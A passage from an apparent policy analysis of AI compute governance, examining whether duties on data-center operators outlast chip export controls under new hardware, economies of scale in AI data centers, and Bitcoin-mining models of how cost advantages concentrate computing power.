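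According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies when a data center supplies such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, which could perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a 90-day training run, a fifth of the EU's threshold for models. The rule therefore covers customers well below the frontier. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, but operators can apply this exemption only if they know what their customers are doing.

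Operator duties can also depend on chip specifications, as the 12 million limit does. If a future chip is ten times as fast, 75 of them will reach the limit, and the government may want to raise it. But this is a much smaller problem than the one with limits on individual chips. A designer can get a chip under a limit of 21,000 TPP by making it slightly slower, but slower chips don't help a customer get under a limit on total TPP, because the customer needs more of them to do the same work.

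Some operator duties, such as identifying customers, keeping records of what they rent and admitting inspectors, need no chip specifications and would apply equally to GPUs, photonic chips or any other hardware. The government could also set the threshold in megawatts or dollars. These metrics have flaws too, since a more efficient chip does more per megawatt, but unlike TPP they would still be defined if chips stopped doing digital arithmetic.

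### Two changes of hardware

Suppose a startup designs a much better AI chip and has TSMC make it. Nvidia's share falls, and a government that relied on Nvidia to screen customers or track chips has to deal with another company. Something like this is already happening as Google and Amazon design more of their own chips. Fabrication would still be a chokepoint, though. Under the factory rule, TSMC would have to presume the new chip needed a license until the startup qualified as a trusted designer, so the government would hear about the chip before the first one shipped.

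The better device might not need an advanced factory. Manufacturers commonly build photonic circuits, which compute with light, on 45-nanometer or older production lines. Dozens of companies, including several in China, have such lines, which don't need EUV machines. The factory rule covers only 16/14-nanometer and newer processes, so it would not apply. The government could write a new rule for photonic devices, but it would have to enforce the rule at many more factories, some outside its reach.

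This second case threatens controls on chip supply, but the effect may be less drastic in practice. Most photonic processor designs rely on ordinary digital chips and memory to store the model and control the calculation. If those parts have to be as advanced as today's, TSMC and the memory makers remain chokepoints. Supply controls would fail only if older factories could make the entire system.

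Neither change would by itself move chips from large operators to small ones. Anyone who bought the new devices in bulk would still need sites, power and networks, and a duty to report large customers would apply to them from the first day. Whether cheaper hardware would let new companies become large operators depends on why the existing ones are large.

### Does control over operators last longer?

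If only the hardware changes, duties on operators should outlast controls on chips. But operators can also move abroad, and many are already foreign.

An American company remains subject to American law when it moves a data center abroad. The government can require the company to report on its sites in Malaysia as it does for those in Texas, although inspecting them would need Malaysia's consent. To escape American law, the company would also have to move its headquarters, and the November rule makes that harder. Chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now need a license unless the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A hyperscaler that moved its headquarters to Singapore would need a license for every new chip it installed there.

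Foreign operators are harder to control. A Malaysian neocloud has no duty to register with an American agency, and the agency can't send inspectors to its offices. But the neocloud needs chips, so the United States is imposing a duty on foreign operators by threatening their supply. Under the November rule, data centers that already supply significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or risk being cut off from future exports.

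The threat of withholding new chips works better when compute is growing quickly. A neocloud that gets no new chips can keep running its old ones, but if the world's compute continues to grow 2.6x a year, its share of the total will fall to 38 percent of its original level after one year and 15 percent after two. If growth slowed to 20 percent a year, the neocloud would still have 69 percent of its original share after two years, and might decide that its Chinese customers were worth more than new chips.

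Control over operators outlasts control over chips only where the US government can regulate the operators directly. Elsewhere, control over operators depends on control over the chip supply, so hardware from older factories would weaken both. The US government would then have to persuade other governments to impose the duties themselves. Little would change for operators headquartered in the United States, which have most of the world's AI compute.

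Neither kind of control works fully in China. Chinese operators owe no duties to the US government, so it can't make them report a training run. US controls on chip sales can keep these operators short of compute, but they can still buy Chinese chips and smuggled ones.

### When the designer also owns the chips and trains the models

Google fills all three roles, and through 2025 it kept all its TPUs, so there were no sales of finished chips for the government to license. A rule aimed at the design stage would have had Google regulate itself as a buyer. Google DeepMind also had no outside cloud company to check on it.

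Google still has to buy from other companies to get its TPUs. TSMC knows how many TPUs it has made, Broadcom helps design and supply them, and the memory makers know how much memory they delivered. A regulator could compare these records with the number of TPUs Google declares in its data centers. If TSMC had made 2 million and Google declared 1.5 million, Google would have to account for the other half million. Nuclear inspectors similarly check a plant's declared uranium against what went in and came out.

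The supply-chain check would show the regulator how much compute Google had, but someone would have to inspect Google's own records to find out what Google was doing with it. The check is still most valuable for companies like Google, because it replaces part of the independent evidence that a separate cloud provider would supply.

The check would be less reliable for a device made in older factories, since Google could order it from several manufacturers in different countries, or perhaps build its own factory. The regulator would know who the operator was and could demand an inventory, but would have fewer outside records to check it against.

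Google has begun supplying TPUs to outside users such as Anthropic, which gives the government a transaction to regulate and means a second company has records of what those chips are doing. Google could therefore be the chip designer, owner and AI developer all at once for a smaller proportion of TPUs, even if its share of the world's compute kept growing.

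## Economies of scale that do not depend on the chip

Premise 3 is that the factors keeping the number of operators small do not depend on the type of hardware. To test it, we need to know why large operators have lower costs than small ones. Site-level economies of scale are savings from making one data center larger, such as sharing a grid connection among more chips. Firm-level economies of scale are savings from one company running more compute, wherever that compute is located, such as a lower price per chip on a large order.

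Site-level economies of scale keep data centers large enough to find, and firm-level economies keep the number of companies small enough to regulate easily. A new chip could remove the reason to build large sites without removing the reason for companies to be large.

### How big the sites and budgets are

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. Bogaart and colleagues project that these four companies and Oracle will together spend about $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Analysts expect the five to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030, nearly five times what they spent in the past five years, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

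Sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in one data center has doubled every seven months, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. By November 2026 the largest site was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs a data center for Anthropic. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

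Google has the most compute of any company, but Meta has the largest site. Epoch AI lists 13 Google sites running in May 2026, with 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total. The largest, at Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000, less than half as many as Meta's Prometheus. Google's advantages seem to come from its total compute, though its sites are also large. All but one had enough chips to meet the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110.

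*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives figures for more than 60 very large sites worldwide, some still under construction in July 2026. These sites total about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Seven companies owned 78 percent of all compute sold by the end of 2025, so ownership is much more concentrated than location.

### The cost of a useful hour

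Suppose a chip draws 1 kilowatt and costs $1.50 an hour in capital. That covers the chip, its share of the building and a return for investors, spread over the chip's life. The cost of an hour of useful work is then

cost = (capital + power × PUE × electricity price) ÷ utilization.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overhead use half a kilowatt for every kilowatt that reaches the equipment. Utilization is the share of hours in which a chip does useful work.

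| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| Electricity cost per hour | 5.5 cents | 12 cents |
| Utilization | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per useful hour | $1.94 | $3.24 |

Operator B pays $1.30 more than A. If B had A's cooling and electricity price, its cost would fall by only 13 cents, because the chip costs far more than the power it uses. If B instead kept its chips as busy as A does, its cost would fall to about $2.03, which would close more than 90 percent of the gap.

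The $1.50 is an invented figure, but a plausible one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $44,000 per kilowatt. Of the $44 billion, $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. An operator that had to recover all of it in five years and pay investors 15 percent a year would need $1.50 an hour. (Buildings last longer than that, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

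The same split shows how different chips would affect the two operators. In the table, a chip that uses a tenth of the power also cuts the $14 billion to a tenth, because most of that money pays for power supply, cooling and space, while a chip at a tenth of the price cuts only the $30 billion.

| Chip | A's cost | B's cost | How much more B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chip | $1.94 | $3.24 | 67% |
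| A tenth of the power | $1.34 | $2.16 | 61% |
| A tenth of the price | $0.79 | $1.40 | 76% |

A chip that needed no fast links to other chips would leave the first row unchanged, apart from some savings on network equipment. None of these chips helps B catch up with A. The cheap chip puts B further behind in percentage terms, because electricity becomes a larger part of the cost and B also pays more for it. The next section considers how much market share A would gain from such a gap.

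### Power, cooling and construction

A larger site can share one substation and one set of permits among more chips, but very large sites also need new power lines and plants. SpaceX wants up to 6 gigawatts for a proposed site in Cochise County, Arizona, and cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). That is $0.6 billion per gigawatt, about 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost to build and equip a gigawatt of total facility power. A 5-megawatt site can often use existing lines, so a bigger grid connection isn't clearly cheaper per chip.

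Power contracts favor large companies more than large sites. A utility that builds a plant for one customer wants assurance that the customer will still be paying in fifteen years, and Google can offer that at twenty places at once. Many companies are also arranging their own supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would operate entirely off-grid.

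A chip that did the same work with a tenth of the power would at first make all this much less important, because a gigawatt site would need only 100 megawatts. But if operators then installed ten times as many chips, they would need the full gigawatt again.

Large sites spend less on cooling in proportion to their size. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 across data centers and 1.45 across respondents' largest sites. Weighting sites by capacity lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), so small sites must be well above 1.36. Google reports 1.09 across all its data centers in 2025.

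Size explains only part of this. Large sites also tend to be newer, and 27 percent of respondents to the survey work in data centers more than 15 years old. The operator matters as well. Structure Research (2026) reports an average PUE of 1.21 for hyperscalers in 2025 and 1.38 for companies that provide data centers to others. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper funded by Amazon's cloud business, suggests that this is because a company that chooses its own servers can design them together with the cooling, while a landlord has to cool whatever its tenants bring.

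Better cooling saves little money. Lowering B's PUE from 1.5 to 1.1 would save 3.2 cents an hour, or 2 percent of what B spends on a chip. Better cooling matters more where power is scarce. With a 100-megawatt grid connection, an operator can run 91 megawatts of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.1 but only 67 megawatts at 1.5.

Construction, with land and cooling equipment, makes up most of the remaining $14 billion per gigawatt. Google's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 65 percent for servers and networks and 35 percent for data centers, nearly the same split as in Epoch AI's estimate. A larger project can spread the cost of design and permits over more chips. But a huge campus is mostly the same hall repeated, so these savings probably level off well below a gigawatt. A company that has built the same hall twenty times also builds faster, even when it builds in many places. The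 sites Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

If chips cost a tenth as much, buildings and power equipment would rise from 32 to 82 percent of the capital cost, and skill in construction would matter more.

The strongest reason for putting so many chips in one place is that chips training a single model have to exchange data constantly. If a new chip didn't need fast links, an operator could use fifty sites of 20 megawatts instead of one gigawatt site, and would give up only modest savings on cooling and construction. Each small site would hold about 16,000 H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, too few for the old reporting threshold. The facility lever would then have to rely on companies' own inventories. (Developers can already train across several sites to some extent.)

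### Credit, bulk orders and engineers

Cheap borrowing is a bigger advantage than cheap electricity. With the same capital cost of $44,000 per kilowatt and the same five-year life, an operator that pays investors 5 percent a year must earn $1.16 per kilowatt each hour to cover its capital costs, while one that pays 10 percent must earn $1.33. The 17-cent difference is more than operator B's entire hourly electricity cost per kilowatt.

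The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers mostly out of their own earnings, but this is becoming harder. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing about 70 percent a year while their cash from operations was growing only 23 percent, and projected that spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta spent more cash than they brought in that quarter. A European fine and an inventory of TPUs for sale added to Google's shortfall.

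The largest operators now need outside money, but lenders trust them. Meta will invest 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas. It will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029, which gives its partners a very profitable tenant. S&P Global judged in September that the boom had not yet developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com buildout fragile.

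A cheaper chip would reduce the amount a newcomer has to borrow, but it would not change Meta's credit rating. A cluster of 50,000 H100s with its building costs about $2.8 billion at Epoch AI's typical price. If the computing hardware cost a tenth as much, the total would still be about $1.1 billion, because the building and power equipment would cost the same.

Large companies can also place orders years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Google had commitments to buy $924 billion worth of equipment, capacity and other supplies, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Orders like this probably get discounts, although suppliers rarely publish them. Ordering early also secures a place in the queue while chips are scarce. That place would matter less if dozens of older factories could make a new device, as might happen with photonic chips, but the discounts would probably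 remain.

The cost of engineers per chip falls as a fleet grows. Suppose an operator needs 200 specialists, at $500,000 a year each, to keep its chips running well. That $100 million a year comes to 0.3 cents per chip-hour with 4 million chips and 29 cents with 40,000. Small operators may also have trouble hiring such people at any price. More than half of the operators that Donnellan and colleagues surveyed have difficulty finding qualified candidates. A new type of chip would make some of the specialists' knowledge obsolete, but every operator would then need people to write new software, and the largest would again pay the least per chip.

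### Keeping the chips busy

Utilization accounted for most of the difference between A and B, so it matters whether large operators can keep their chips busier. One reason to think they can is that they have more customers, whose busy periods come at different times.

Suppose each customer needs 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and customers' needs vary independently. With *n* customers, average demand is 100*n* chips, but its standard deviation is only 100√*n*. If the operator keeps enough chips to cover demand two standard deviations above the average,

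utilization = 100*n* ÷ (100*n* + 200√*n*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2/√*n*).

Under the formula, which does not depend on the chip, an operator with 4 customers achieves 50 percent, like operator B, and one with 64 achieves 80 percent, like operator A.

The benefit of pooling shrinks fairly quickly, however, as an operator adds customers. An operator with 640 customers reaches 93 percent utilization, and ten times as many customers can add only a few points more. In this example, an operator needs just 8,000 chips to reach 80 percent. Pooling is therefore a good explanation for why thousands of tiny operators would struggle, but not for why there are five hyperscalers instead of fifty. It explains that small number better when the customers are frontier developers. If each customer needed 100,000 chips on average, the operator would need 8 million chips to reach 80 percent.

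Real customers' demand is also less independent than the formula assumes. Office workers in one country use AI during the same hours, and most developers want more compute during a boom. A company that trains its own models can work around this by using the quiet hours for research.

Small owners can get some of the benefit by renting out computing capacity they don't need, as SpaceX did when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. They should find this easy at present. The hourly price of GPU time rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- to fourfold. The 30-point gap between A and B therefore probably overstates the difference in today's market, though it would become more realistic if the shortage ended.

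A chip that needed no fast links would make it easier for a broker to pool spare chip time from thousands of owners. Even small owners could then keep their chips busy, and regulators who wanted to know what the chips were doing would ask the broker.

### Spreading the cost of a model over its users

Frontier developers also benefit from economies of scale as firms, even when they rent all their compute. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a model into a one-time cost for initial training, a much smaller cost for adapting the model to particular uses, and a small cost for each answer. A developer with more users can spread the training cost more widely, so a $1 billion training run costs $200 per user with 5 million users but $2 per user with 500 million.

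The fixed cost limits how many developers can survive:

number of developers ≤ (industry revenue − running costs) ÷ fixed cost per developer.

If developers together earn $100 billion a year more from customers than it costs to serve them, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, at most ten can break even. If that margin doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, at most six can. Korinek and Vipra describe rising training costs as a growing force toward natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They add that the market is also growing, and they think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

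The evidence so far doesn't point to a monopoly. In September 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4, but a year later 14 companies had models that beat the original version. xAI went from its founding to third place in 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. In late 2025, five frontier developers still had compute of the same order of magnitude. But few companies could afford to enter, and in 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders or staff of a smaller developer that had been trying to compete.

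The paper discusses other advantages that could reinforce themselves. Users tend to stay with the product they know, and their use supplies some training data. A developer with the best internal model can also use it to build the next one faster. METR's findings suggest that this may already be happening at Anthropic. All these advantages would exist on any hardware. Korinek and Vipra suggest that breakthroughs in neuromorphic or quantum computing might ease concentration in the market for chips, which is separate from the market for models.

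A cheaper chip would lower the fixed cost only temporarily if developers kept scaling up. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems grew by a factor of 3.09 a year. At that rate, spending would return to its old level about two years after a tenfold price cut. If larger models stopped being much better, the saving would last and more developers could afford to compete.

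This argument explains why there are few developers, but premise 3 is about operators, and OpenAI and Anthropic could rent from fifty operators as well as from five. The argument supports the premise only indirectly, because a developer that needs a gigawatt would rather deal with a few suppliers that can each provide a large part of it.

### Which advantages would survive a new chip

| Advantage | Belongs to | A tenth of the power | No fast links | A tenth of the price |
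|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Site | Mostly lost | Weaker; small sites can use existing lines | Matters more |
| Power contracts | Firm | Weaker | Survives | Matters more |
| Cooling | Site and firm | Mostly lost | Survives, but no longer forces sites to be large | Matters more |
| Construction | Site and firm | Weaker | Survives mainly for firms | Matters more |
| Borrowing | Firm | Survives | Survives | Weaker; newcomers borrow less |
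| Bulk orders | Firm | Survives | Survives | Weaker in dollars |
| Engineers | Firm | Survives | Survives | Matters more |
| Pooled demand | Firm | Survives | Survives, but brokers can copy it | Weaker in dollars |
| Training cost spread over users | Firm (developers) | Survives | Survives | Survives while scaling continues |

"Matters more" means accounting for a larger share of total cost. The table holds the amount of computing constant, but operators would probably respond to cheaper or more efficient chips by installing more of them, which would restore much of what the table shows as lost.

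Premise 3 is therefore much safer for companies than for sites. Large sites depend on today's chips needing both a lot of power and fast links. Most company-level advantages don't depend on this, but some, such as pooling, are also available to medium-sized operators, so the number of operators may not stay at five or seven.

### What makes growth harder

Large sites attract opposition. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). The share who told Pew that data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in the summer. In New York, a Seneca tribe and the Sierra Club are fighting a 500-megawatt project in court, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. The state has not decided whether the governor's July order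 on very large data centers covers the project. Arizona's attorney general asked Cochise County to delay its December 9 vote on the SpaceX site. So far opposition has stopped only some projects, and Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that many massive ones are still coming.

One place can also run out of power. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceX is building a 1.2-gigawatt plant to bring its chips fully online. Waiting is expensive because AI hardware loses around 20 percent of its value each year, according to IEEE ComSoc (2025). At that rate, a gigawatt site with $30 billion of computing hardware would lose about $3 billion during six idle months. This helps explain why companies build gas plants instead of waiting for the grid.

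Local opposition and power shortages limit the size of sites more than the size of companies. A hyperscaler that loses a vote in one county can build in another, but a startup with a single project may not recover. So these problems could spread compute across more sites while the same companies, or even fewer, own it.

A company that owns a lot of hardware risks losing money when better hardware appears. Suppose a chip arrives at a tenth of today's price. Operator A's old chips would still be worth running, since their electricity costs only 7 cents per useful hour, while a new chip costs 79 cents per useful hour in total. But competition would push rental prices down toward 79 cents, far below the $1.94 that A must earn per useful hour to recover the cost of its old chips. If the new chip also used a tenth of the power, A might have to scrap its old chips wherever power was short, because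 each uses as much electricity as ten new ones. A newcomer would have no such losses. Existing operators with other profitable businesses could absorb them, but a neocloud that had borrowed against its chips might default.

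## How small cost advantages turn into large shares of computing power

Operator A in the example above can supply a useful hour of computing for $1.94, and operator B can for $3.24. To work out how they would divide a market, we need a model of how much each would build. Economists have made such models for Bitcoin mining, where companies with different costs also compete by running large numbers of chips. Two of these models predict different effects from better hardware.

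Bitcoin miners run machines that guess solutions to a puzzle. Whoever finds one first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger and receives newly created bitcoins. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. Adding machines therefore doesn't increase the total rewards, and a miner with 10 percent of the computing power gets about 10 percent of them.

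### Competing for a fixed prize

In *Bitcoin*, Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) set the total prize at 1. Each miner i buys computing power at a constant unit cost c_i. If all miners together buy Q units, miner i's share x_i is the number of units it buys divided by Q.

Buying one more unit raises a miner's share by (1 − x_i) ÷ Q. The new unit earns 1 ÷ Q, but it also dilutes the earnings of the units the miner already has, and a bigger miner loses more this way. A miner keeps buying until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

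(1 − x_i) ÷ Q = c_i, so x_i = 1 − c_i × Q.

If c* stands for 1 ÷ Q, the prize per unit of computing power, this becomes

x_i = max(1 − c_i ÷ c*, 0).

A miner whose cost is above c* would lose money on its first unit, so it does not mine. Since the shares must add up to 1, the miners' costs determine c*.

Suppose one miner's costs are 20 percent below those of an active rival. Because the rival is active, its cost is less than c*, so the cheaper miner's cost is less than 0.8 × c*. The cheaper miner therefore has more than 1 − 0.8, or 20 percent, of all the computing power in the market, however many other miners there are.

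If four miners have costs of 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, their shares add up to 4 − 3.8 ÷ c*, which equals 1 when c* is 1.267. The cheapest miner gets 37 percent and the others get 21 percent each. A fifth miner with a cost of 1.3 stays out. If the cheapest miner's cost were also 1, the fifth could enter and get a share of about 2 percent.

Profits differ even more than shares, because each miner's profit is the prize times the square of its share. The miner with the lowest cost earns about three times as much as each of the others. *Bitcoin* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2022), the journal version of the paper, applies this to real mining data. In October 2020, c* was about $0.93 per exahash (a billion billion guesses). A miner with a cost of $0.88 should have had 5.4 percent of all computing power, and one with a cost of $0.83 should have had 10.8 percent and four times the profit.

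A miner stays out of the market if its cheaper rivals' cost advantages add up to 100 percent or more, where each advantage is the percentage by which a rival's costs are below the miner's. Operator A's costs are 40 percent below B's, so A would have at least 40 percent of the market if B took part, and three operators like A would keep B out. If B kept its chips as busy as A does, the gap would be only about 4 percent, and keeping B out would take about 25 operators like A.

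### Adding returns to scale

The analysis so far has assumed that a miner's unit cost is the same at any size. Arnosti and Weinberg also consider a version in which rewards depend on each miner's quantity raised to a power α greater than 1. With α = 1.25, a miner that doubles its spending gets 2.4 times the weight in the contest, so a second unit of effective computing power costs 74 percent as much as the first.

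In this version, a miner with a share x of the prize spends α × x × (1 − x) when it has bought the most profitable amount. It makes a loss if it spends more than x, so it takes part only if α × (1 − x) is at most 1. Every active miner's share must therefore be at least 1 − 1/α. With α = 1.25, the minimum share is 20 percent, so at most five miners can take part, even if they all have the same costs. With α = 1.05, at most 21 miners can take part.

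Returns to scale can also protect miners that aren't the cheapest. Suppose α is 1.25 and five miners with costs of 1 each have 20 percent of the computing power. A startup with a new chip that lowered its cost to 0.84, 16 percent below the incumbents', would still stay out because it could not profitably grow large enough to benefit from its lower costs.

The limit of five assumes that returns to scale continue at every size, but AI operators save less from pooling customers and sharing engineers as the operators grow. An exponent of 1.25 might describe the difference between 4,000 and 40,000 chips fairly well but exaggerate the difference between 1 million and 4 million.

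### How smaller miners could catch up

*Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021) describes two more obstacles to expansion. Miners have limited access to cheap electricity, so each additional unit of computing power costs more to run than the one before. Replacing old machines also has adjustment costs, such as installation, delivery delays and lost mining time.

Their model has two stages. In the first, each miner decides what fraction of its old machines to replace with the newest kind. In the second, miners choose how much computing power to run, as in the model without these obstacles, but a miner running h units pays an extra γ × h² ÷ 2. The number γ measures how tight the capacity limit is. With a prize R and total computing power H,

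share of miner i = (R − c_i × H) ÷ (R + γ × H²).

When γ is zero, this is the same as Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, with R ÷ H in place of c*. When γ is greater than zero, the miners with the lowest costs stop expanding sooner and leave room for miners with higher costs.

The first stage determines how new hardware affects each miner's costs. Suppose the newest machine has a unit cost of 0.7. With the adjustment costs that Capponi and colleagues treat as a reasonable lower bound, every active miner replaces all its machines but closes only half the gap between its own cost and the newest machine's. The miner with a cost of 0.8 falls to 0.75, and a miner with a cost of 1 falls to 0.85. The lowest-cost miner's advantage shrinks from 20 percent to 12 percent because its cost was already closest to the new machine's.

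The table applies the formula to the same five miners, with costs of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1.3. The capacity limit is set so that the cheapest miner's last unit costs about 1.01 to run, instead of 0.8, with the old machines.

| | Cheapest miner | Each of the middle three | Costliest miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machines, no capacity limits | 36.8% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Old machines, capacity limits | 30.3% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
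| New machines, no capacity limits | 30.2% | 20.9% | 7.0% |
| New machines, capacity limits | 25.3% | 20.5% | 13.2% |
| Old machines, capacity limits for all but the cheapest miner | 42.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

In the third row, the miner with the highest costs enters only if its setup cost is less than 0.5 percent of the prize. The last row departs from the paper's assumption that every miner faces the same γ. If the cheapest miner can escape the limit, it gets a larger share than it would with no limits.

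### Why the models disagree

Capacity limits explain only part of the disagreement, because in the table new machines make mining less concentrated even without those limits. The rest comes from what the models assume about upgrading. In Capponi and colleagues' model, the newest machine has the same unit cost for every miner. Without adjustment costs, a miner that upgraded completely would have the same costs as its rivals, even if it paid twice as much for electricity.

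Arnosti and Weinberg's 2022 model splits unit cost into the price of hardware and the cost of operating it. Active miners usually all buy the best hardware available, so the remaining differences are in electricity, cooling, land and wages, which new machines don't remove. New hardware should therefore make mining less concentrated when costs differ because some miners have old machines, but may not when some miners run the same machines more cheaply.

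An earlier version of the Capponi paper, *Pitfalls of Bitcoin's Proof-of-Work* (Capponi and Alsabah, 2019), made different assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion, that better technology concentrates mining. In that model, miners develop their own hardware and have no capacity limits. A saving of one cent per unit is worth more to a miner with more units, so miners that already have low costs invest more in research and increase their cost advantage. In the journal version, *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, investment spreads out mining unless larger miners have a significant advantage in acquiring new hardware. Without capacity limits, if only the lowest-cost miner of the five got the new machine, its share would rise from 37 to 40 percent.

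### The evidence from mining

Capponi and colleagues offer a calibrated example and a regression. The example uses Bitcoin's actual computing power and its average reward of $20 million a day from January 2020 to April 2021. It assumes 20 miners whose costs are evenly spaced between that of the most efficient machine and the break-even point. The miners' shares of computing power become more even after they invest, but their costs are invented, so the example illustrates the model without testing it.

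Without capacity limits, doubling the reward should double computing power. The regression tests this by comparing three-month changes in computing power with changes in the reward over the previous three months, and the estimated exponent is 0.29. By that estimate, doubling the reward raises computing power by about 22 percent, on top of its usual growth.

This is good evidence that miners can't expand quickly. It is weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because manufacturers were selling machines months before they could deliver them, and those delays would produce the same pattern. The 102 observations overlap heavily, since the period covers only about 17 separate quarters. More importantly, a regression on total computing power can't show who owned it, so it doesn't test whether new hardware helped small miners.

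Surveys also support the capacity limits. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin mining pushes sustainability agenda* reports that miners in a Cambridge survey named limited deployment capacity and hardware supply as the main barriers to expansion. But earlier Cambridge surveys, which Capponi and colleagues cite, found that small miners worried more than large ones about raising money for new equipment and had trouble getting the latest machines on time. For this reason, the model gives miners with higher costs higher adjustment costs too, but they still replace the same fraction of their machines as everyone else.

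### Which assumptions fit AI

Both models describe operators better than frontier developers. A company that rents out 10 percent of all AI chips at the going price earns about 10 percent of the rental revenue, much as in mining. A developer with 10 percent of the compute might get half the customers if its AI model is the best, or almost none if it isn't.

#### A growing prize

AI revenue is growing, while the models hold the prize fixed. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, a larger prize doesn't change shares, because every miner doubles its computing power when the prize doubles. But with capacity limits, a larger prize increases small miners' shares. In the second row of the table, doubling the prize would raise the highest-cost miner's share from 7 to 10 percent and lower the lowest-cost miner's from 30 to 28 percent.

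The result changes if operators make the prize grow by building more compute. Suppose total revenue grows with total compute raised to a power e, between 0 and 1. The same derivation, without capacity limits, gives

share of operator i = (1 − c_i ÷ c*) ÷ (1 − e),

where c* is now revenue per unit of compute. If e is 0.5, doubling the compute raises revenue by 41 percent, and four operators with costs of 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 have shares of 53, 16, 16 and 16 percent. The cheapest operator's share is much larger than the 37 percent it gets with a fixed prize. Adding chips now reduces the earnings of its existing chips by less, so it has less reason to stop expanding. Nobody has a reliable estimate of e for AI, but any value above zero makes cost advantages more important.

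#### Different products

Bitcoin pays the same reward whichever miner wins, but AI customers may care whose chips they rent. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (Levy, Weinberg and Zhou, 2025) adds to the mining contest a stage in which miners sell block space to users. Miners compete to sell the same product to patient users, who can wait for any miner's block, but users who need the very next block face a monopolist because only one miner produces it.

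A company that needs a few hundred chips for inference can choose among many operators, as a patient user can. A developer that needs 100,000 linked chips next month may find only one or two operators with enough available. These differences in customers' needs can keep an operator with higher costs in business, which neither contest model accounts for. They can also strengthen the largest operators, since few others can offer clusters of that size.

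#### Capital and electricity

Electricity makes up more than 80 percent of Bitcoin miners' cash operating expenses, which exclude buying machines, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. AI data centers spend a much larger share of their money on capital. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion, and its *The finances of AI* attributes 60 percent of that to servers. Analysts at Bernstein estimate that such a site would use about $1.3 billion of electricity a year, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. That is 15 percent of Epoch AI's total, and the estimate assumes a rather high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

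At that price, an operator that paid half as much for electricity as its rivals would have total costs only about 8 percent lower. Under Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, that would guarantee it 8 percent of the market. Operator A gained a much bigger advantage by keeping its chips busier.

#### Limits on the largest operators

Even hyperscalers face shortages of power and chips, which supports Capponi and colleagues' assumption that the lowest-cost operators can't expand freely. But these limits keep rising, since Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site doubles every seven months.

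Capacity limits also seem tighter for small operators, which can't reserve chips as early or look for power in as many places. If so, AI is more like the case in the last row of the table, where these limits increase the largest operator's share.

### What each model predicts for a new kind of chip

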